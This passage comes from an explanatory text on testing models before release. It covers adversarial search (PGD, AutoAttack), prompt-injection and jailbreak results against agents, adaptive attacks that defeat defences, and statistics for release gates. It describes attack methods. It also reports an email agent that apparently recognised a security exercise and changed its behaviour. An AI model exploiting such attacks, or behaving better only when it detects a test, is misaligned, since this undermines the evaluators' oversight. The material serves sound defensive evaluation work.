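Noise and drift happen by accident, but an attacker searches for inputs on which a model fails, and may find one even if random damage to inputs almost never causes a mistake. The result of an adversarial test therefore depends on both the model and how good the search was.

### The threat model

Testers first write a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change. The table gives invented threat models for the X-ray candidate and the booking agent.

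| | X-ray candidate | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | The whole model, from a leaked copy | How the agent replies to emails, but not its instructions |
| May change | Each pixel, by at most 4 of 255 brightness steps | The text of emails sent to the agent |
| Wants | An urgent X-ray to go unflagged | The agent to cancel another patient's appointment |

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which changes to an input do the most damage (a white-box attack), while one who sees only the model's answers has to experiment (a black-box attack). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes training an image classifier that was right 46% of the time under the paper's strongest white-box attack and 64% of the time under black-box ones. It is safer to assume a white-box attacker, because models sometimes leak.

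The permitted changes must leave the right answer intact, as with blur and noise. They also simplify what an attacker could do. An intruder who can alter pixels could swap in another patient's X-ray, and a score under small changes doesn't measure that risk. The group has to prevent such swaps with access controls.

### Searching for the worst small change

The usual search for classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works like this:

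1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the permitted range around it.
2. Calculate the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and its gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has left the permitted range, move it back to the edge.
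5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps 100 times, then start again from other random points.

In symbols, each round replaces the image x with

Π[x + α × sign(∇L)]

where ∇L is the gradient, α is the step size and Π is the correction in step 4. Take a pixel with brightness 120, a limit of 4 and a step of 2. If brightening it keeps raising the loss, the pixel goes to 122, then to 124, and stays there.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which no run finds a permitted change that makes the answer wrong. A weak search can only make this figure too high.

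PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that when a model is almost certain of its answer, the computer may round the gradient to zero, which leaves the search with no direction to follow. A model can therefore look robust only because it is overconfident. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions.

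Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, another white-box attack and a black-box attack. They ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. Croce and Hein recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence.

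Whether a model passes can depend on which attack is used. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the same 1,000 photographs under PGD and AutoAttack. One model, a ResNet-101, had a robust accuracy of 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack, so it would meet a 45% threshold with PGD but not with AutoAttack. A release requirement should name the attack and its settings.

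### How robust classifiers are now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the top results:

| Data set | Largest change per pixel | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

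Changes of four brightness steps cause the leading ImageNet model on the leaderboard to misclassify about a fifth of the photographs it otherwise gets right. The newest model listed dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

Making a model more robust also makes it less accurate. Developers usually do this by adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. Bunzel compared 30 ImageNet models trained this way with ordinary models of the same design and found that the robust ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. If the X-ray candidate lost that much sensitivity on clean images, the loss would be nearly three times the group's tolerance of 0.03. The group would have to decide whether an attack is likely enough to justify missing additional urgent cases every day.

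Image classifiers that are robust to small changes in their input can still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two classifiers' answers. They also tested 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the images. These models' choices matched an individual participant's 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% between participants and 50% for guessing.

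### Certified bounds

A certificate replaces the search with a proof that no permitted change can alter the answer. One method limits how fast the model's score can change. Suppose the score f(x) is positive for "urgent" and negative for "not urgent", and that changing the image by a distance d can never change the score by more than K × d. The answer then cannot change within a distance of

|f(x)| ÷ K

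If the score is 0.5 and K, called a Lipschitz bound, is 1, the certified radius is 0.5. For a deep network, multiplying the bounds of all the layers gives a valid K, but it is often so large that the radius is too small to be useful, so researchers design networks that keep K small. Another method, randomized smoothing, averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of the image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), these two approaches currently give the best results when distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.

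*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the Lipschitz method to models with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, the best model had a clean accuracy of 57.0%, and its predictions were both correct and certified at a radius of 36/255 on 41.2% of images. For a second model, trained for a radius of 1, the corresponding figures were 41.0% and 22.4%.

The gap between these certified figures and the leaderboard's is even larger than it looks. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by four brightness steps gives a distance of about 6.1, which is 43 times the certified radius of 36/255. A certificate is better evidence than a failed search, but for now it covers much smaller changes and comes with a much less accurate model.

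### Attacks on language models and agents

Text has no natural equivalent of a four-step brightness limit, so threat models for language models usually specify where the attacker can write. In a direct attack, the user tries to persuade the model to do something it should refuse, such as help with a harmful request. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for somebody else. This is the main danger for the booking agent, since anybody can send it an email.

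A good score on one kind of attack does not guarantee a good score on another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of direct injection attacks but 3.77% of those hidden in content. The two sets of attacks differed, so hiding the instructions may not account for the whole gap.

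Success rates also vary widely between models. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised according to a language-model judge and 15.4% according to a rule-based check. By the judge's count, the rate was 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku's score on its legitimate tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt its work would often have succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 3.2% because a spending cap cut its runs short. An agent that stops before it reaches the malicious text can't obey it, so before crediting a model with robustness, testers should check how many of its runs finished.

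*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these recent tests, a public competition. The attacker controlled part of one email, file or web page, could read the conversation so far, and knew which harmful action to aim for. An attack usually counted as a success only if it caused that action and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

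Real attackers rarely know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test longer exchanges, which could be more dangerous. The tested models now have successors, but the effect of repeated attempts is still relevant. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet participants found at least one successful attack for 13 of 37 harmful behaviours. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). The group should therefore ask how many emails an attacker could send, as well as how often one email works.

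### Why a fixed attack set overstates robustness

A fixed set contains attacks that somebody wrote before seeing the defence under test. A real attacker sees what fails and tries something else. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) measures the difference on 100 harmful behaviours:

| Attacker | Behaviours obtained, no defence | Behaviours obtained, layered defence |
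|---|---|---|
| Uses fixed prompts | 33 | 11 |
| Adapts, but never sees the replies | 70 | 41 |
| Adapts after seeing the replies | 72 | 48 |

The defence helps against every attacker, but it prevents two thirds of the successes in the fixed test and only one third against the strongest attacker. Even with the defence, the number of behaviours obtained rises from 11 in the fixed test to 48 against the strongest attacker. Most of the increase appears even when the attacker can't see the replies, so hiding the model's refusals would not have made it much safer.

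The same thing has happened to many other defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller effect for agents. Some of the defences that did best on fixed tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. To save money, the paper ran its adaptive tests on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the 50% is not an estimate for all cases.

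The results of testing with a fixed set of attacks also depend on which models those attacks originally worked on. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from the competition on other models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, but none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a more vulnerable model, succeeded on Opus. A release test made up of old attacks that worked on weak models could therefore find no failures in a strong candidate without testing it seriously.

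Attacks collected from the incumbent create a different bias. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. A candidate identical to the incumbent would therefore appear to have fixed some of its weaknesses. The group can reduce this bias by replaying the attacks on both models and comparing only the replay results.

Results also go out of date when the model changes, even in a minor update. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the point release that followed, about three times Fable 5's rate.

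*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), concludes that security tests have to keep evolving because attackers do. For the hospital group, a fixed set of tests is still an easy way to check that old faults have not returned. To judge robustness, the group also needs attackers who adapt to each model. They should have the same time, number of attempts and access for the candidate and the incumbent. The group should set these limits in advance, since a team that wants to release its candidate could otherwise stop the attack early.

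### The rule of three

Suppose the attackers find nothing. If the true failure rate is p and trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model shows no failures on n independent test requests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a test with no failures puts the upper bound at 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 requests. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 requests would still have a 59% chance of showing no failures on all 520 prompts.

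The rule of three can easily mislead, as a public experiment shows. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes inviting strangers to make an email agent reveal a secret. The agent received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders and revealed nothing. The rule gives an upper bound of 0.075%, or one in 1,333, on the success rate per email.

But the emails were far from independent trials. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. After about 500 emails, the agent noted in its memory that it was probably the subject of a security exercise, and it also began skipping emails that looked like attacks. Later trials therefore tested an agent with a warning in its memory that an agent in ordinary use might not have. Counting senders instead of emails raises the bound to 0.19%, but the senders weren't independent either, because they all faced the same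 agent with the same memory. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 6,000 failed attempts and warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

### How much evidence a clean sheet provides

An upper bound says which failure rates the data rule out. A release decision also needs to know how strongly a clean result favours "acceptable" over "unsafe". Kaur compares an unsafe model with failure rate p_u and an acceptable one with a lower rate p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is

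Λ = [(1 − p_u) ÷ (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

If an unsafe model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one fails half as often, the unsafe model is 0.77 times as likely as the acceptable one to get through 520 prompts without a failure. Someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being unsafe should lower that to 44% after seeing this result, which is little reason to release it.

The group's profile requires a ratio of at most τ = 0.01, the standard it derived from the costs of the two errors. Solving for n gives the number of clean trials needed:

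n ≥ ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − p_u) ÷ (1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ ÷ [p_u × (1 − r)]

where r = p_s/p_u. Kaur's sample sizes for r = 0.5 are:

| Unsafe failure rate | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires about ten times as many trials. If a team can afford at most N trials, there is a rate below which even a perfect result falls short:

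p_min ≈ −ln τ ÷ [N × (1 − r)]

Kaur defines a single result's "evidential ceiling" as the most it can show within such a budget. With 100,000 trials, τ = 0.01 and r = 0.5, p_min is about 1 in 11,000. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty to find failures that happen once in 100 requests but far too few to reliably find those that happen once in 100,000.

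The number of clean trials needed depends heavily on the choice of r. If an unsafe model fails in 1% of trials, 459 clean trials are enough when an acceptable model never fails, 915 when it fails half as often as the unsafe one, and about 4,560 when it fails 90% as often. A developer could make the test look easier by comparing an unsafe model with one that never fails, so the profile should state both failure rates.

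A single failure is harder to interpret. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts, it would fail about five times on average in a test of 520 prompts, and exactly one failure is nearly seven times as probable from the acceptable model as from the unsafe one. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, one failure is instead about 1.5 times as probable from the unsafe model. Whatever the rate, a failure that testers can reproduce proves that the model is capable of that behaviour, while a test with no failures can't prove that it is incapable of it. If the booking agent sends a patient's records to a stranger even once, the group should not release it on the grounds that this happened less often than expected.

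### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

The formula also applies to expert attackers who adapt as they go. The two failure rates become elicitation rates: q₁ is the chance that one attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After n failed campaigns,

Λ = [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Kaur gives two hypothetical procedures that each succeed against 90% of unsafe models. One also succeeds against 10% of acceptable models, and the other against 85%.

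| | q₁ | q₀ | Λ after one failed campaign | Failed campaigns needed for τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the models well | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 3 |
| Breaks nearly everything | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 12 |

The second procedure usually succeeds against acceptable models too, so when it fails, the attackers may just have performed worse than usual. If it succeeded 90% of the time against both acceptable and unacceptable models, its failure would be no evidence that a model is acceptable. When a red team advertises a 90% success rate against unacceptable models, the group therefore also needs to know how often it succeeds against acceptable ones.

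When a test is meant to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, one failed campaign by attackers who can find the specific fault provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed set. A group that can't afford more prompts should look for attackers who can find the fault it fears.

### Where the calculation is fragile

Prompts written from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so they don't count as independent trials. The usual correction divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to about 2%. This correction is approximate, so Kaur recommends a statistical model of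 the clusters for the final figure.

An adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains, because each message depends on the earlier ones. For a second trial, the team has to start again with a different attacker and no shared memory. The competition's huge total is less impressive for the same reason. Its most successful template accounted for 63 near-identical attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

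Elicitation rates are even harder to estimate. For q₁, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the fault, so they can measure how often the attack finds it. For q₀, they need a model known to be acceptable, which is harder to establish. Suppose ten campaigns against the first model succeed nine times and ten against the second succeed once. The estimates are 0.9 and 0.1, as in the table, but the 95% confidence intervals extend down to 0.555 for q₁ and up to 0.445 for q₀. At those values, the group would need 21 failed campaigns instead of three. Assuming the worst for both rates at once is very cautious, but it shows that the apparent savings depend on control experiments that testers still have to run.

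The candidate may also differ from the control. If it recognises the test and behaves better than usual, as the email agent may have done, the true q₁ is lower than the estimate from the control, and the clean result is weaker evidence.

A clean result applies only to the kind of inputs tested. Kaur found that the prompts within each of two popular sets of harmful prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Most of those queries were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show whether the sets resemble real attacks.

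Kaur advises relying on other evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks for failures too rare to test. Dziemian and colleagues call for systems that limit what an agent can do, and Willison would not use an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage. The hospital group could let the booking agent propose cancellations but require a receptionist to confirm them. Testers could then use the agent's credentials to try to cancel an appointment and check that the calendar blocks it, which takes a few attempts instead of 92,097.

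## Comparing a new model with the model it would replace

The hospital group now has results for both models on the same X-rays. It has to decide whether the candidate's sensitivity at each hospital is no more than 0.03 below the incumbent's. Its profile requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the change, not just the measured change, to be above −0.03.

### Scoring both models on the same cases

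Suppose one hospital supplies 1,000 urgent X-rays, with these results:

| | Candidate flags | Candidate misses |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent flags | 863 | 37 |
| Incumbent misses | 23 | 77 |

The incumbent finds 900 of the 1,000 cases and the candidate finds 886, a measured loss of 0.014. The whole loss comes from the 60 X-rays on which the models disagree, called the discordant cases, because the other 940 count equally for both models.

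Using the same X-rays usually makes the comparison more precise, because the variance of a difference is

Var(candidate − incumbent) = Var(candidate) + Var(incumbent) − 2 × Cov(candidate, incumbent)

The covariance is positive when both models tend to succeed on the same cases and fail on the same cases, as two versions of one product usually do. If the group tested each model on its own batch, the covariance would be zero. Here is what that would do to the result:

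| | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Both models on the same 1,000 X-rays | 0.0077 | −0.029 to +0.001 |
| Each model on its own 1,000 X-rays | 0.0138 | −0.041 to +0.013 |

Only the paired interval stays above −0.03. With separate batches, the group would need about 3,200 urgent X-rays for each model to get the same precision.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared a language model with a compressed version that scored 0.79 percentage points lower across several benchmarks. The drop could have been noise when they treated the two scores as independent, but comparing the models answer by answer gave a p-value of 0.000017.

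They used a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant cases. If two models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. In the X-ray example, the chance that 37 or more of 60 disagreements would go against an equally good candidate is 4.6%, so at the usual 5% level the candidate would be judged worse than the incumbent. Yet its loss is within the tolerance, so it should pass at this hospital. The group wants to know whether the loss is smaller than 0.03, but McNemar's test checks only whether there is any loss.

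A language model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming questions. If two models each answer about half of them correctly, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing, and by 8 points with pairing. If the testers also average several answers to each question, 2 to 4 points are enough. The booking agent should therefore handle each test email several times.

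The group can check its method by comparing the incumbent with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test on two samples from one model. If the comparison regularly finds a difference between such samples, the method is faulty.

### Three release rules

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three rules that are easy to confuse. D is the measured change in the score, σ is its standard error and ε is the tolerance. For a 5% error rate, z is 1.645.

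- **Point estimate:** release if D ≥ −ε.
- **No detected harm:** release if D + zσ ≥ −ε.
- **Non-inferiority:** release if D − zσ ≥ −ε.

The no-detected-harm rule allows release unless the data show that the candidate is too bad, while the non-inferiority rule requires data showing that it is good enough.

Suppose the candidate's measured sensitivity is 0.05 lower than the incumbent's, with a standard error of 0.02. The upper bound is −0.05 + 1.645 × 0.02 = −0.017, which is above −0.03, so the candidate passes the no-detected-harm rule even though its measured loss exceeds the 0.03 tolerance. With four times as many X-rays and the same measured loss, the standard error would be 0.01 and the upper bound −0.034, so the candidate would fail. A team using this rule can therefore improve its candidate's chances by collecting less data.

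Zhang and colleagues calculate what happens when a candidate is truly 0.20 worse than the incumbent and the tolerance is 0.05. With a standard error of 0.10, the no-detected-harm rule releases it 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule 0.08% of the time. The same formulas give the other entries:

| Standard error | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 9% | under 0.001% |
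| 0.10 | 7% | 56% | 0.08% |
| 0.20 | 23% | 81% | 0.8% |

As the noise grows, the chance of releasing this bad candidate rises under all three rules. It approaches 50% under the point-estimate rule and 95% under the no-detected-harm rule, but never exceeds 5% under the non-inferiority rule.

The no-detected-harm rule does even worse with many slices. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, each slice had 512 cases and a tolerance of 0.02. The harmful candidate lost 0.022 on one slice and gained 0.08 on all the others. These are the shares of 20,000 trials in which each rule released it:

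| Rule | 1 slice | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| Exact non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% |

"Exact" means that the test calculates its probabilities from the binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. The no-detected-harm rule gets worse because it includes a standard correction for multiple tests. With 32 slices there are 32 chances of a false alarm, so the rule requires stronger evidence of harm in each slice. That suits a researcher who wants to avoid reporting harm that isn't there, but in a release gate it favours the candidate.

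The candidate in this simulation was only just beyond the tolerance, and all three rules would catch a much worse one more often. The borderline case still matters, because a gate with a stated error rate of 5% must pass any candidate beyond the tolerance at most 5% of the time. That rate applies to each release separately, so small permitted losses can still add up over several releases.

### Acting on a probability of regression

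A gate can also estimate the probability that the candidate is too much worse than the current model. Zeloni and colleagues' gate, on which the hospital group based its versioned profiles, does this. For each slice, it starts by treating every pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k passes in n cases, its estimate of the pass rate is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. For example, 18 passes in 20 cases give parameters of 19 and 3 and an average of 19/22, or about 0.86.

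The gate draws many random pass rates for each model from these distributions and combines the slices using their weights. The regression risk is the share of draws in which the candidate falls more than 0.03 below the baseline. The gate blocks the candidate if this risk is 0.8 or more, sends it to a human reviewer if the risk is at least 0.5 (0.4 in a stricter profile), and otherwise releases it.

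Zeloni and colleagues simulated candidates that were truly 0.05 worse in every slice, using test sets of 20 to 200 cases. The stricter profile still released 22.2% to 35.1% of them, depending on the size of the test set. A point-estimate rule released 29.3% to 41.8%, and the default profile did no better, releasing 29.8% to 43.9%.

The thresholds explain most of this. A regression risk below 0.5 means roughly that the estimated loss is smaller than 0.03, so this threshold is nearly the same as the point-estimate rule. A threshold of 0.4 requires only slightly more evidence. To get something like a non-inferiority test, the group would have to release only candidates with a regression risk of 0.05 or less, and few would qualify with 20 to 200 cases.

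The stricter profile gives only modest protection, and it also holds back some candidates that are no worse than the baseline. When the two models were equally good, the gate sent the candidate to review or blocked it in 24% to 49% of trials. It released 71.5% to 99.4% of candidates that were truly 0.05 better, slightly fewer than the simple rule did.

The gate also treats the two models' results as independent, even when both models answered the same questions. Zeloni and colleagues call this cautious because it exaggerates the uncertainty, which they say leads to more reviews and blocks. It does lead to more reviews, but it can also turn a block into a review, because extra uncertainty pulls the regression risk down towards 0.5 when the measured loss is above the tolerance. Zeloni and colleagues list a paired version as future work.

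### Many slices, one candidate

The group's candidate has to pass a test at each of four hospitals, and each test has a 5% error rate. Using four tests doesn't require a stricter level for each one, because a bad candidate would have to pass all four to get through.

Suppose the candidate is too bad at the fourth hospital. The gate can release it only if it passes there, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Results at the other three hospitals can only lower the chance of release. The argument works for any number of slices, whether or not their results are related. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The same reasoning applies to drug trials. The FDA warns that more endpoints usually mean more false conclusions, but its guidance lists trials that must succeed on every primary endpoint among the exceptions.

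An unnecessary correction blocks good candidates. Zhang and colleagues simulated a safe candidate that was 0.01 better than the incumbent on every slice, again with a tolerance of 0.02 and 512 cases per slice. This is how often it passed:

| Slices | Each tested at 5% | 5% divided by the number of slices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% |
| 8 | 69% | 16% |
| 32 | 24% | 0% |

Even without a correction, a good candidate has more chances to fail as the number of slices grows. More data per slice solves this problem. With 2,048 cases per slice and no correction, the candidate passed in nearly every trial, even with 32 slices. This calculation assumes that every requirement is mandatory, and it does not cover combining different kinds of test.

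Testing several candidates on the same certification data is different, because only one has to pass for a release to go ahead. As with repeated runs of one candidate, each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly beyond the tolerance. Without a correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The simulated candidates' errors were independent, but successive versions of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so the real increase would be smaller by an unknown amount.

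The group can avoid the correction by choosing one candidate on development data and testing only that one on the certification data. It can also fix an order in advance, test each candidate at the 5% level and stop at the first failure, but this works well only if the best candidates come first.

Public rankings of models involve many such comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions. Claims that one model ranked above another held up only when the analysis accounted for both the pairing of results by question and the number of comparisons.

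### Choosing and judging on the same data

Developers often try many small changes, keep the one with the best validation score and release it if it beats the current model. The best score reflects luck as well as quality, so it is too high on average. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) measured how often this process leads to a false improvement, an update that is no better than the old model on new data. A tie counts as a false improvement because replacing a model has drawbacks of its own.

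The updates were new decision thresholds and mixtures of models, with 173 variants to choose from in tasks with two possible answers. The BRIDGE gate usually works with 1,800 labelled cases that the models were not trained on:

1. Split the cases into three parts.
2. Choose the best variant on two parts and compare it with the current model on the third. Do this three times, so that each part serves once as the judge.
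3. Pool the results and resample them 20,000 times to find the gain that 95% of the resamples exceed.
4. Accept an update if that gain is above 0.005, and choose the final variant on all 1,800 cases. Otherwise keep the current model.

The final variant can differ from those judged in step 2, so the gain calculated in step 3 is not a strict confidence bound for it. Sunaryono therefore checked every accepted update on reference data that played no part in the choice. The table gives the share of accepted updates that were false improvements:

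| Data | Accept every validation gain | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| 11 new data sets | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,400 synthetic tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% |
| 12 retrospective clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0% |
| 39 supporting data sets | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 14 further data sets | 25.6% | 1.0% |

Between 38% and 64% of accepted updates were false improvements when the validation score rose by half a percentage point or less, compared with at most 4% when it rose by more than two points.

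The clinical run had no false improvements among 1,199 accepted updates, but the evidence is weaker than that count suggests. The 12 tasks came from only six sources, and all the false improvements under the simple rule came from two families of health surveys. When Sunaryono treated each source as one unit, the reduction in false improvements was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The run was also planned after an earlier one, on the same tasks but with a different main score, had failed one of its criteria.

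The clinical score was net benefit, which here valued one extra true positive as much as avoiding four false positives. The current models used a standard threshold not chosen for this purpose, so part of the gain came from correcting the threshold. The accepted updates raised the number of flagged patients from 98 to 386 per 1,000. About 91 of the additional flags were correct and 197 were false. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether doctors accept the four-to-one valuation and have time for the extra patients.

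Other methods that separate choosing from judging did nearly as well. Setting aside part of the 1,800 cases for the final judgement gave false-improvement rates of 0% to 3.2%. BRIDGE accepted 1.1 to 1.9 times as many updates as this method, because it uses every case in turn for both choosing and judging. McNemar's test did badly when applied to the same data used to choose the update. Of the updates it accepted, 12.0% were false improvements on the 11 new data sets and 34.8% on the synthetic tasks. The test assumes that the two models were fixed before anyone saw the data. It also measures plain accuracy, while the updates were chosen for a different score.

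BRIDGE also rejects many good updates. It kept only 34% to 80% of the updates that the simple rule accepted and that truly gained more than 0.005. Missing some small improvements may be acceptable for a hospital whose current model already works.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the 5% limit of a non-inferiority test. They are the share of accepted updates that were bad, which depends on how many bad updates the developers propose. The 5% limit applies to the chance that a given bad candidate passes. BRIDGE also requires an improvement, while the hospital group would accept a small loss.

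### How many cases the X-ray test needs

The group wants at most a 5% chance of releasing a candidate that loses more than 0.03 at any hospital. If the candidate is truly as good as the incumbent at all four hospitals, the group wants an 80% chance that it passes at all four, which is called the joint power. At 80%, the test would still block one in five such candidates.

Zhang and colleagues give a formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, a mathematical limit on how far an average can stray from its true value:

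n ≥ W² ÷ (2γ²) × [√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β)]²

- W = 2 is the width of the range of possible results for one X-ray, from −1 (only the incumbent is right) to +1 (only the candidate is right).
- γ = 0.03 is the distance between the true change, zero, and the limit.
- α = 0.05 is the permitted chance of a false release.
- K = 4 is the number of hospitals.
- β = 0.2 is the permitted chance of a false block.

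The result is 2,222 × 11.98, or about 26,600 urgent X-rays per hospital. A hospital with 140 urgent cases a week would need more than three and a half years to collect them.

A normal approximation for paired data is much less demanding. If the two models are equally good, the variance of the result for one X-ray equals the share of discordant cases, p, as Kübler and colleagues show. The group then needs

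n ≈ p × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ γ²

Here z₁ is 1.645, for the 5% error rate. To keep the total chance of a false block at 20%, the group allows 5% at each hospital, so z₂ is 1.645 as well. If the models disagree on 6% of urgent X-rays, n is 0.06 × 10.8 ÷ 0.0009, or about 720 per hospital. That takes just over five weeks.

The numbers differ so much because the formulas assume different things:

| | Hoeffding | Paired normal approximation |
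|---|---|---|
| Cases | Independent and representative of the slice | The same |
| Disagreement between the models | Nothing assumed, so the formula allows for the worst case | About 6%, known in advance |
| Shape of the errors | Nothing assumed | Close to a bell curve, which requires enough discordant cases |
| Error rate | At most 5% at any sample size | About 5% |

The 720 changes if any of the inputs do:

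| Change to the example | Urgent X-rays per hospital |
|---|---|
| None | 720 |
| The profile's two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at the lower end | 870 |
| Five candidates tested on the same data, with a correction | 1,050 |
| The candidate is truly 0.01 worse | 1,620 |
| The models disagree on 18% of cases | 2,160 |

The last row shows the worst realistic case, in which pairing would save nothing. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for the discordant share. For two models with a sensitivity of 0.90, the share can range from 0 to 18%, and at 18% their errors are unrelated. The group should estimate the share on development data before it orders any labels. It can also count the disagreements partway through the test and adjust the sample size, as long as nobody looks at which model was right.

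Both formulas assume that cases are independent, but several X-rays of one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients, and so do several attack prompts written from one template. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, cites work by Miller in which standard errors were sometimes more than three times as large once they accounted for repeated answers to the same question. Evaluators commonly correct for this by resampling whole patients or questions, rather than individual X-rays or answers, when they calculate the uncertainty.

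### When there are too few cases

Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on real models, which were small networks that recognize handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits was a slice with a tolerance of 0.03. They tried ten times to release a new model, and the gate blocked every attempt.

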